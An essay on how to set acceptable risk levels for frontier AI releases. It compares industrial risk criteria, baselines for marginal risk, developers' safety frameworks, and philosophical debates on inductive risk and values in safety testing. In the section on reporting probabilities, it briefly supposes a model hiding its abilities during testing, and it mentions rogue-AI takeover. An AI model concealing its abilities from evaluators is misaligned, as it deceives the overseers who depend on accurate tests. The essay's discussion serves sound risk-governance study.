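The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. An AI release with an estimated 1 in 10,000 annual risk of an accident that deadly would meet this criterion.

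The Netherlands has a much stricter criterion. As Koessler and colleagues give it, an event that kills 10 × N people should have a yearly probability of no more than 10⁻⁵/N². If d is the number of deaths, then N = d/10, and the limit becomes

0.001 / d²

For 1,000 deaths that is one in a billion a year. The release exceeds the limit by a factor of 100,000.

The release passes the British criterion as written, but that criterion sets the same limit for all accidents with at least 50 deaths, however large. HSE's guidance for chemical sites extends the criterion by treating it as one point on an F-N curve, a graph that plots how often accidents kill N or more people against N. The guidance gives the line a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. For d deaths, the limit becomes (1/5,000) × (50/d), or 0.01/d. For 1,000 deaths, that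 is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the release fails.

| Criterion | Yearly limit for an event with 1,000 deaths | Result for a release at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, as written | 1 in 5,000 | Passes by a factor of 2 |
| HSE, extended with a slope of −1 | 1 in 100,000 | Fails by a factor of 10 |
| Dutch | 1 in 1 billion | Fails by a factor of 100,000 |

The limits for individuals would give a different result again, placing the release far inside the broadly acceptable region. The release causes an expected 0.1 deaths a year. Spread evenly over a country of 70 million people, that is a yearly risk of 1 in 700 million per person.

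Much of the gap between the British and Dutch limits comes from how they treat the size of a disaster. On the British line, an event ten times as deadly must be ten times rarer, so expected deaths are the same at every point. The Dutch limit has a slope of −2, which means the same event must be a hundred times rarer. In effect, it treats one disaster with 1,000 victims as worse than 1,000 accidents with one victim each.

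There is a case for giving extra weight to deaths in a large disaster, which can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a whole community and shake trust in government. The argument against this is that each death is equally bad for the person who dies, and a country that spends extra to prevent deaths in large groups may end up with more deaths in total. The HSE guidance mentions research that questioned this weighting, and favours using expected deaths to judge whether an operator has done enough. More accurate safety evaluations of an AI model would not help anyone choose between these views.

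HSE describes its figures as guidelines to apply with common sense, and Dutch authorities weigh an activity's risk of large accidents against its benefits, so exceeding either criterion does not lead to an automatic ban.

### Ways around the value judgement

Some risks are so large or so small that all reasonable people would agree on whether to accept them. If a model had an even chance of starting a deadly pandemic, its developer should clearly not release it, whatever the theory of acceptable risk. In such cases the estimate practically settles the decision, and the argument from acceptable risk mostly fails. But the limits in the table, all produced by regulators, run from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in a billion, so the highest is 200,000 times the lowest. Many risk estimates for frontier models could fall within a range that wide.

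Agreement that low risks are acceptable is also less secure than agreement that high risks are unacceptable. HSE notes that some people consider certain hazards morally unacceptable at any probability. Anyone who takes that view of human extinction would not accept a small chance of it in return for cheaper software.

Another way to avoid the judgement is to borrow a limit from an established industry. The first difficulty is choosing the unit. Aviation limits apply per flight-hour and nuclear limits per plant-year, and a chatbot has no obvious equivalent of either. If a developer applied the one-in-a-billion limit to each request, a service with 100 million requests a day could cause a catastrophe every ten days without exceeding it. The same limit applied to each year would allow one catastrophe in a billion years.

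Limits borrowed from other industries also reflect the political decisions behind them. HSE derived its criterion for large accidents from the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and after improvements ministers deemed the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE warns that the resulting figure applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. An AI release resembles a chemical plant even less than those do. Even so, a developer that wanted a looser limit than a chemical plant's would owe the public an explanation.

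Cost-benefit analysis compares a release's expected harm with its benefits, so it doesn't need a borrowed limit. In the example, the release causes 0.1 expected deaths a year, which comes to £165,000 at HSE's value of £1.65 million per death. Applying the maximum factor of 10 raises this to only £1.65 million. A successful frontier model could easily bring more benefit than that, so the release would pass the analysis even though its risk is 100,000 times the Dutch limit. Giving large disasters extra weight could reverse the result, but the Dutch and British criteria differ on how much weight to give them.

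Ziosi and colleagues also consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty, and note that it is hard to apply to public goods and to harms that are difficult to quantify. HSE objects that the method sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough benefit could justify any danger. It also adds up gains and losses without regard to who receives them. Its main advantage is that it makes values explicit. Anyone can dispute a figure such as £1.65 million per death, which is impossible when a developer has never written its figure down.

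### The choice of baseline

The example assumed that everyone agreed on how much risk the release added. This added risk, called marginal risk, depends on what the evaluators compare the release with. In another invented case, the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack would be 10 in 100,000 if language models did not exist. With the models already available it is 30 in 100,000, and a new model would raise it to 34. A rival is about to launch an equally capable model, which would raise it to 34 anyway.

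| Baseline | Chance under the baseline | Risk added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No language models | 10 in 100,000 | 24 in 100,000 |
| Models already available | 30 in 100,000 | 4 in 100,000 |
| The rival's model as well | 34 in 100,000 | 0 |

If the limit on added risk is 10 in 100,000, releasing the same model would exceed the limit when measured against the first baseline but not against the other two.

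Koessler and colleagues favour marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but want developers to express it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also think that the right baseline is often unclear, and that a developer which includes its rivals' future models in the baseline may behave recklessly because it expects them to do the same. A takeover by a rogue AI system has no natural baseline, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which otherwise uses the world without language models as its baseline, makes an exception for loss of control.

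Developers have compared their models' risk with very different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues list human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each release adds little risk over the one before but the total keeps growing. In the invented case, ten releases that each added 4 in 100,000 would all have passed, but together they would more than double today's risk.

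A fixed baseline prevents that drift. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns against using existing AI models as the baseline.

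The moving baseline has a serious argument behind it. If attackers can already get the same help from a rival's model, a developer that holds its own model back prevents little harm and deprives everyone else of the benefits. This is true of a single decision, but when every developer reasons this way, each can truthfully say that its own release made little difference while the total risk passes any limit the public would accept. Marginal risk against today's models is therefore useful for predicting the effect of a single release, but deciding whether the overall risk is tolerable requires a fixed baseline or a limit on the total.

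The comparison can also go out of date after release, especially if the developer has published the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds little risk if it only matches cheap, existing tools. But it notes that a comparison on release day does not establish how much harm will follow, since others can train the model further and weaken its protections. It recommends agreeing in advance on events that would trigger a new comparison.

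### What developers have said they will accept

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

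Setting a risk tolerance was one of the companies' weakest areas. Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. None of the twelve companies stated a tolerance that combined probability with severity, and none documented how it had arrived at its tolerance.

Several companies described the scale of harm they meant to prevent. xAI named more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind referred to severe harm without defining it. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from OpenAI's framework what probability of severe harm the company would accept. A promise to prevent such harm does not specify an acceptable probability, because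 a company can reduce the probability to zero only by releasing nothing.

California's SB 53 has a similar gap. As Anterola and colleagues summarize it, the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This sets a threshold for the size of the harm but doesn't specify how likely that harm must be for a release to be unacceptable. Harm thresholds also vary. An event that killed 1,000 people would exceed those of SB 53 and xAI, but would fall short of OpenAI's "thousands" unless it also gravely injured many others.

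Stelling and colleagues graded the companies' written frameworks, which may not match what the companies do. Several companies have since revised their frameworks. The reviewers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped G42, one of the companies they graded, write its framework. But the finding about probability is easy to check against the documents and doesn't depend on how the reviewers weighted their criteria.

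Developers can reasonably argue that a number such as 1 in 10,000 would suggest more precision than current risk estimates have, and that a company might adjust its estimates to fit. But Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer without a stated tolerance still sets one implicitly, through the safeguards it decides are good enough. Outsiders then struggle to examine the tolerance or notice when the company relaxes it.

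The reviewers also found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had clauses allowing them to judge their safeguards by what competitors were doing, which made the baseline a moving one. Anthropic's framework at the time allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had already reached the dangerous ability without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

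### Proposals for common thresholds

Common thresholds would make it harder for one developer to justify weak limits by pointing to another's. Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, published recommendations in February 2025 after consulting people from companies, universities, civil society and government. They advise developers to leave adequate safety margins, to compare each model with a suitable baseline, and to map the likelihood of each bad outcome against its severity. They also want thresholds to be set through discussion among many affected groups.

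Raman and colleagues define intolerable risk more broadly than most developers do. Besides weapons and cyberattacks, they include large-scale discrimination, manipulation and economic disruption. These last three harms build up over many small decisions, so a limit on single disasters would miss them. Including them makes it harder to set one numerical limit for all risks, because there is no agreed way to compare a biased hiring system with a chance of an epidemic. Raman and colleagues do not draw explicit red lines. They aim for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", and prefer to err on the side of safety when data are scarce.

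Anterola and colleagues went further in July 2026 and tried to calculate a common minimum. For each way of attacking, they multiply the number of attempts a year (N) by the chance of success (P) and the average harm from a success (h). They then subtract the same product for a world without AI and add up the differences:

added harm = Σ (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

Finally, they scale the total according to who can use the model.

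One analysis starts from an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It calculates that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. It uses the $1 billion figure in SB 53 as a reference point for what is acceptable. To keep the added damage below that figure, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were public.

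Anterola and colleagues present these figures as illustrations. Most of the inputs are their own judgements, and they don't count any benefit from defenders using the same model. About $50 billion of the added harm comes from phishing and other low-skill crime, where defensive AI may help most. Even without that $50 billion, about $18 billion of added harm would remain.

The $1 billion threshold from SB 53 is more doubtful than the total compared with it. SB 53 applies that figure to a single incident, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, while their total covers a year of mostly small crimes. The threshold is also only 0.2% of the $500 billion baseline, so any widely used tool that made cybercrime slightly easier could exceed it. The calculation also leaves out the benefits to legitimate users. A reader could therefore accept every estimate in the model and still reject the conclusion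 that public access is unacceptable.

The proposed minimum for cyber ability doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete all of The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack range, within a fixed computing budget. The rule requires the lower confidence bound on the success rate to be above zero, and with the chosen statistical method a single success is enough. By April 2026, both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the range. OpenAI had classed GPT-5.5 as High under its own framework, while Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold.

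Anterola and colleagues defend this trigger by pointing out that no model before 2026 had completed the range. That marks a real change in ability, and an auditor could check it. But the first model to do something new may be harmless or intolerable, depending on who can use it and what they would do with it. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a defensible number for biological weapons. Their trigger for automated AI research is a break in the trend of AI progress, and they give no estimate of the harm that would follow.

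## Whether values enter the testing itself

If choosing a risk threshold is a value judgement and estimating a risk is a factual matter, it seems sensible to give the two jobs to different people. Scientists would measure the risk, and a regulator or legislature would decide how much to accept. People who disliked the decision could still trust the measurement, and scientists would influence policy only through the facts they reported.

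The US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, put forward the best-known version of this idea in 1983. It recommended that agencies keep the assessment of risks distinct from the choice of what to do about them, which it called risk management. The Council was concerned mainly with chemicals that might cause cancer. It accepted that assessment would still involve judgement, because assessors had to choose between plausible assumptions where the science was incomplete, and it wanted agencies to write guidelines for those choices.

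### A two-stage test for AI systems

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a similar division for AI. In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of inputs over which that limit applies, ε. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which society sets by tolerating some accidents for the sake of mobility. In the second stage, engineers check whether the system's probability of failure stays under δ, which they can do without access to its internal workings. Because the authority publishes both values beforehand, a developer can't quietly loosen the limit after a bad result.

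Their example is a car's automatic braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians. Testers take images that the system classifies correctly and make many copies of each, slightly altered with glare, lens scratches or sensor noise. For each copy, they record the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, or do so after a mathematical transformation, the testers can calculate how often a random alteration would cause a mistake. They average the results over all the images and add a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the resulting upper bound is no higher than δ.

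The certificate covers random failures within the chosen range of inputs, but not inputs outside that range or attackers who search for a weakness. That makes the method a poor fit for a general-purpose chatbot, whose users can type anything and whose most worrying users are attackers. Levy and Perl also acknowledge that when testers add typing errors to a sentence, a language model's confidence scores often do not follow a bell curve. In one comparison the method's estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true values, but the formal guarantee no longer held.

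Very strict limits also require enormous samples. Levy and Perl borrow aviation's one-in-a-billion limit for the braking system and calculate their margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for sampling error. To get a margin as small as δ, with a probability α of being wrong, testers need

n = ln(1/α) / (2δ²)

samples. With δ at one in a billion and α at 1%, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. Testing a million images a second would take more than 70,000 years. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, about 2.3 million samples would be enough. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and have yet to certify a real one.

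Even when the method works, the engineers in the second stage have choices to make. If the scores do not follow a bell curve, the engineers may narrow the range of inputs until the scores do, as long as they say which inputs they excluded. Someone also has to choose α. Both choices affect how likely an unsafe system is to get a certificate, and philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century that such choices are partly ethical.

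### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic version of the argument. Others had already pointed out that scientists' values influence which problems they study, and that scientists have biases like anyone else. Rudner found this unconvincing, because a defender of neutral science can reply that choosing a problem comes before the science begins, and that bias is a failure to do science properly. Rudner wanted to show that even a perfect scientist would have to make value judgements:

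1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to judge that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner pointed out that people would demand much more confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone. He also wondered what probability the scientists of the Manhattan Project had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had not demanded a higher one.

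The philosopher Carl Hempel later named this problem "inductive risk". The term refers to the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence, together with the consequences of the error.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) revived the argument and extended it to earlier stages of research. Her examples come from experiments that exposed rats to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to test whether it causes cancer. The researchers first had to choose a level of statistical significance, which determines how large a difference between exposed and unexposed rats counts as a real effect. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects, and only a better experiment, such as one with more rats, can reduce both errors. Pathologists then had to decide whether borderline tissue samples were cancerous. Finally, to interpret the results,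 the researchers had to assume either that dioxin is harmless below a certain dose or that any dose carries some risk.

At each stage, errors that understate the cancer risk lead to weak regulation and more illness, while errors that overstate it lead to needless costs for industry. A regulator who sees only the final cancer estimate can't weigh these outcomes separately, because the estimate already reflects the researchers' choices. Douglas concludes that the researchers themselves have to consider the consequences of their possible errors.

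### How the cost of error sets the evidence required

A simple formula makes Rudner's fourth premise precise. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. Treating a safe model as dangerous is a false alarm, which costs C1, for example in delayed benefits. Treating a dangerous model as safe is a missed danger, which costs C2. The expected cost of treating the model as dangerous is (1 − p) × C1, and the expected cost of treating it as safe is p × C2. Treating it as dangerous is therefore the cheaper choice when

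p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If missing a danger and raising a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should treat the model as dangerous when it is more than 50% likely to be so. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff falls to 1%. A cutoff that low in effect puts the burden of proof on anyone who says the model is safe.

The same test result can therefore lead to opposite verdicts. The table below applies three cutoffs to the earlier invented example comparing tests, with thorough elicitation for the easy test. The column headings give the probability of danger after each result.

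| Cost of false alarm : missed danger | Cutoff | Fails easy test (1.4%) | Passes easy test (15%) | Passes hard test (82%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 50% | Treat as safe | Treat as safe | Treat as dangerous |
| 1 : 9 | 10% | Treat as safe | Treat as dangerous | Treat as dangerous |
| 1 : 99 | 1% | Treat as dangerous | Treat as dangerous | Treat as dangerous |

In the bottom row, none of these results would be enough to clear the model. A developer with those costs would need better tests or stronger safeguards before treating the model as safe.

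Dressel's *Inductive risk* derives a more general formula that also counts the consequences of being right. It reduces to the formula above if each error is measured by how much worse its consequences are than those of the right answer. C2, the term for a missed danger, is then the harm that a correct warning would have prevented. If a rival has already published an equally dangerous model, a warning prevents little harm, so C2 is smaller and the cutoff is higher. The choice of baseline can therefore affect how much evidence a developer demands, as well as how it measures risk.

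The formula is a simplification, since it allows only two actions and puts deaths and lost revenue on one scale. But it helps explain why outsiders can learn so little from verdicts alone. Anthropic had doubts about both of its chemical and biological weapons thresholds for Claude Mythos 5, yet it treated the model as having reached the lower one, CB-1, but not the higher one, CB-2. An outsider cannot tell from the two verdicts whether the probability was much lower for CB-2 or Anthropic thought a false alarm would do more harm there.

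### Reporting probabilities instead of verdicts

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects Rudner's first premise, that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. He argues that they should instead report how probable each hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do.

Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. The evidence that it is safe could be good enough for a vet to give it to pet monkeys but not for a doctor to give it to children. If a scientist simply announces that the vaccine is safe, the announcement can't suit both uses. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for every less demanding use. If the scientist instead reports the probability that the vaccine is safe, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own cutoff.

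The same reasoning applies to an AI model that could be released in several ways. Suppose evaluators report a 3% probability that a model could give serious help with cyberattacks. For a public release, a missed danger might be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so 3% would be above the cutoff. For a release to 50 vetted security teams, it might be only 9 times as bad, and 3% would be well under the cutoff. If the evaluators reported only "safe" or "dangerous", decision-makers would not have the probability they need to treat the two releases differently.

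Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is 3% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 3%, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, since someone can be 70% confident that it will rain without first accepting a claim about their own confidence. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his proposal, and admitted that the proposal depends on a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes probabilities. Evaluators of frontier models have no agreed method for turning test scores into a probability of catastrophe.

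There also seems to be a regress, in which scientists need a probability for their probability, then another for that one. Averaging makes the mathematics manageable. If evaluators think the chance of danger is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, they can report 6%. But someone has to decide which possibilities to include. Suppose the team adds a 10% chance that the model hid its abilities during testing, in which case the chance of danger would be 50%, and splits the other 90% equally between the original two figures. The estimate rises from 6% to 10.4%. When to stop looking for more possibilities depends partly on how much it would matter if the evaluators missed one.

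Evaluators also have to express their beliefs in a form that other people can use. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that scientists who advise policymakers cannot avoid value judgements, for practical reasons that include the form in which they have to communicate. Anthropic's risk report, for example, uses categories such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely". An evaluator whose estimate falls near the border between two categories has to choose one, and the choice could affect what a reader does. Reporting the number as well would solve this problem, if the evaluator has a meaningful number.

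### Believing a claim and acting on it

In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes*, Levi (1962) keeps Rudner's first premise but resists the idea that accepting a hypothesis just means acting on it. Rudner's fourth premise depends on a close link between acceptance and action, because mistaken beliefs cause practical harm only when someone acts on them. Levi argues that a scientist can accept a hypothesis as true for the purposes of inquiry and judge the seriousness of a mistake by scientific goals such as truth and informativeness. For instance, physicists had very strict standards of evidence for the Higgs boson, even though nobody's health depended on the answer.

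For example, in its decision on CB-1, Anthropic acted as if the model had reached the threshold without concluding that it had. A developer can therefore take precautions against a danger while its scientists are undecided about whether it is real.

Levi's distinction is less helpful to an evaluator who has to tell a government whether a model is dangerous. Douglas argues that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative and act on them, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of being wrong. An institute that declares a model harmless a week before its launch can reasonably expect the developer to rely on that statement. The institute could avoid some of that responsibility by reporting only probabilities, but it would then be relying on Jeffrey's argument rather than Levi's.

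### Neutral risk assessment and its critics

*Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* (MacGillivray, 2019) defends a modern version of the 1983 separation. MacGillivray accepts that values determine which risks to study, how to frame them and what to do about them. But in the core of the assessment, where scientists weigh evidence, choose models and estimate quantities, MacGillivray says they should aim only to describe the world correctly. MacGillivray argues that Rudner and Douglas wrongly treat risk assessment as a series of yes-or-no hypothesis tests, when its main task is to estimate how large a risk is and how uncertain the estimate is.

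An assessor choosing between two models of how a chemical causes cancer could follow this advice by running both. The assessor could also vary the doubtful assumptions and pass the full range of results to a formal decision analysis, where someone states the values openly. Hiding a safety margin inside the estimate would be worse, because the decision-maker might then add a second margin without knowing about the first. MacGillivray also asks what authority scientists have to weigh social consequences on everyone's behalf, and notes that legal rules already settle many of the choices that Douglas would leave to individual researchers.

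Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) replied the same year in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*. They grant that MacGillivray's criticisms work against some versions of the argument, but think the basic problem remains. Assessors who run several models still have to choose which models to run and how many, which data are good enough to include, how precise a range to give and when to stop. A wider range is more likely to contain the truth but is less informative. No formal method settles how to make that trade-off, and each way of making it favours some people's interests over others'.

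Hicks and colleagues also argue that scientists could use values that the public or its representatives have endorsed, such as an environmental agency's legal duty to protect health, so they would not have to impose their own. In 1996 the National Research Council proposed a model of risk assessment that combined scientific analysis with public deliberation, though it did not discuss how to decide when evidence is sufficient. Hicks and colleagues think the model could be extended to cover that decision.

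The two sides partly agree. MacGillivray accepts that institutions could reasonably weigh the consequences of methodological errors when they write rules for assessors, and Hicks and colleagues want institutions to help with the same choices. They still disagree about whether an assessment can be neutral when those rules don't settle a choice. Dressel argues that an ideal scientist could ignore every consequence outside science and still reach a decision, so value judgements are not strictly unavoidable. But he also argues that in some cases the scientist ought to take those consequences into account. This plausibly describes AI testing. An evaluator could apply a conventional 5% significance level to a test for weapons ability without considering who might die if the test missed something, but that would be hard to defend.

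Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, object to the argument more generally. They agree that all scientific knowledge is fallible, but deny that this alone brings social values into science. They argue that scientists have good scientific reasons for their standards of evidence and rarely accept a theory because of one significant result. Scientists also look for other explanations and test the claim with different methods. More evidence can eventually settle their remaining disagreements, whereas disagreements about social values may never end. *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* (2025), a later version of the paper, describes value-freedom as an ideal for controlling error over the long run, across a whole scientific community.

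This is a strong defence of research that can wait for more evidence, but it is less reassuring about release decisions, which a company may make within weeks based on a few unreplicated studies. Safety testing before a launch is often both policy advice and science done in a hurry. Uygun Tunç and Tunç themselves note that a narrower version of the argument, limited to foreseeable practical consequences and cases where scientists can't withhold judgement, mainly affects policy advice and perhaps hurried science.

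### Reasons for a conclusion and standards of evidence

If values have some place in testing, their role must be limited. Otherwise a company could declare its model safe because it wanted to sell it. Douglas sets the limit by distinguishing a direct role for values from an indirect one.

Values play a direct role when they are the reason for a choice. This is legitimate when scientists choose a problem or refuse to experiment on people without consent, but the desirability of a conclusion is never evidence that it is true. A developer that concludes its model is safe because a delay would be expensive is treating its interests as evidence. Values play an indirect role when they determine how much evidence a scientist should demand, given the consequences of a mistake. For example, a developer might demand unusually strong evidence of safety because a mistake could kill thousands of people.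 One way to tell the two roles apart is to ask whether enough contrary evidence would change the developer's mind.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç argue that Douglas's distinction does not hold up, and the formula gives one reason to worry. Suppose a model has a 4% probability of being dangerous. A developer that considers a missed danger 99 times as bad as a false alarm has a cutoff of 1%, so it will treat the model as dangerous. If the developer gives more weight to its own lost sales and changes the ratio to 9 to 1, the cutoff rises to 10% and it will treat the model as safe. Its values have kept to their indirect role, because it has not altered the evidence or the estimate, yet it has got the verdict it wanted. The distinction can protect the estimate from wishful thinking, but the verdict is protected only if the developer also weighs the two errors acceptably.

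### Value choices in AI tests

Regulators face these questions whenever they decide how much testing to demand. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. EU law also requires regulators to act proportionately. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain what proportionality means for testing, drawing on workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, where several of them work.

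A required evaluation must first be suitable, meaning it provides enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues look for tests that are realistic, sensitive to changes in ability, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. The evaluation must also be necessary, meaning that no other test would be at least as effective with less burden. Finally, its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. The burden includes money, computing, staff time and intrusion into the developer's business.

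Mougan and colleagues apply this to three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap to run but shows the model the relevant sections of code, which contain planted flaws. BountyBench is closer to the way security experts work but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and gives the most reliable statistics, but appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could begin with the cheap test and require the others if there were signs of higher risk. But Mougan and colleagues conclude that choosing the right balance takes "a scientifically grounded normative judgment".

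Under one of their criteria, that judgement would include weighing the burden of a test against the developer's size and capacity. This is fair to small companies, but a small company's model can be just as dangerous to bystanders as a large company's. If a small company does less testing because of this criterion, the public bears a greater risk of a missed danger so that the company can compete.

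Developers choose which threats to test even earlier. They concentrate on biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, while Raman and colleagues would add manipulation, discrimination and economic disruption. Rudner's opponents would say that choosing a topic is not part of the science. That may be true for a research project, but in a release decision people can easily mistake a lack of evidence about a danger for evidence that the danger is small. For example, if a developer never tests for manipulation, its test results can't give it a reason to delay a launch over that risk.

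How much effort to put into elicitation also depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. In the invented example, a model that failed an easy test had a 1.4% chance of being dangerous after thorough elicitation, but 7% after weak elicitation. Suppose a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the cutoff for release at about 2%. Even a fail on the weak test would then leave the probability too high, so the developer would have to treat every such model as dangerous, averaging 0.9 false alarms per model. Thorough elicitation would reduce the average harm from errors to the equivalent of 0.79 false alarms, so the extra effort would be worthwhile if its burden were no more than 0.11 of the harm of a false alarm. If the two errors were equally bad, the extra effort would have no value, because no result of either easy test would stop the release.

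Evaluators must also decide where a "high" or "significant" level of ability begins. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold refers to a model that can "significantly" help people with basic training make weapons. In one Anthropic trial, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Suppose an evaluator ranked the ten chemists' work from best to worst, with no ties, and compared each chemist who had the model with each who did not, making 21 pairs. A standard rank test would find a significant benefit at the 5% level only if the chemist with the model did better in at least 19 pairs. At the 10% level, 17 would be enough. If the number was 17 or 18, the finding would depend on how much risk of a false alarm the evaluator accepted. Even a clear result would not settle whether the benefit was large enough to matter.

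The last choice is what counts as a pass. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Under the rule that Anterola and colleagues propose, one success is enough to require stronger safeguards. Under a rule that required success in most attempts, the same results would not have been enough. The stricter rule makes sense if attackers can easily keep trying, while the looser one might suit an attack that exposes the attacker after a single failure. The choice therefore depends partly on facts about the attack, but also on whether it would be worse to require unnecessary safeguards or to omit necessary ones.

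### What full reporting can remove

Some of these choices matter much less if evaluators publish enough detail. If a report gives all ten results from The Last Ones, a reader can apply any pass rule. If it gives the chemists' individual scores, a reader can choose another significance level or decide how large a benefit has to be to matter. To this extent, Jeffrey and MacGillivray are right that the evaluator can report the evidence and leave the verdict to someone else.

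Evaluators can also publish the assumptions behind their scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark score supports a wider claim only when combined with further assumptions. They recommend that researchers state the claim and the assumptions it needs, give the evidence for and against each assumption, and narrow the claim to what the evidence supports. For example, an evaluator who wants to infer real hacking ability from a simulated attack would have to state how closely the simulation resembles a defended network. A reader who doubted the resemblance could then reject the wider claim and still use the score.

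Publication cannot recover evidence that the evaluators never collected.

| Choice | What full reporting allows | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Threats to test | Readers can see which dangers the testers left out | There are no results for those dangers |
| Elicitation effort | Readers can give less weight to a poor effort | Nobody knows what more effort would have found |
| Where "high" begins | Readers can apply their own definition to the scores | The tasks may not measure what that definition requires |
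| What counts as a pass | Readers can recount the results under another rule | A small number of attempts still leaves a wide margin of error |

Full reporting also carries a risk, because detailed results on weapons or jailbreaks could help attackers. Evaluators therefore have to weigh this risk against the public's ability to check their work when deciding what to withhold. They can show the full results to a government or an outside reviewer, but everyone else has to rely on a summary.

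Choices that nobody can undo after a test are best made openly before it begins. Hicks and colleagues compare inductive risk with the ethics of experiments on people, where institutions have developed training, guidelines and review boards to help researchers with difficult judgements. Before anyone has seen a result, a similar review for an AI model could settle the list of threats, the elicitation budget and the rule for stopping. Under Levy and Perl's scheme, the authority would have to make these three choices as well as setting δ and ε, because a developer that made them could meet a strict limit by testing less.

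## Release rules tied to test results

Before evaluators run a test, a developer or regulator can set rules for what will happen once the result is in. These rules differ in how much they leave to judgement, and a test result can have any of four roles in them.

| Role of the result | After a worrying result | After a reassuring result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| It decides | The developer may not release | The developer may release | A pass mark for a licence |
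| It forbids | The developer may not release | Other considerations can still prevent release | A ban on models above a fixed level of risk |
| It triggers a step | The developer must do something more before release | The developer can skip that step | A duty to add stronger safeguards |
| It informs | The result counts against release | The result counts in favour of release | A risk assessment that executives weigh against benefits |

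Most safety frameworks set thresholds that trigger further requirements when a model reaches them. For example, when OpenAI's model Astra reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking, OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards. It released the model once it judged the safeguards sufficient.

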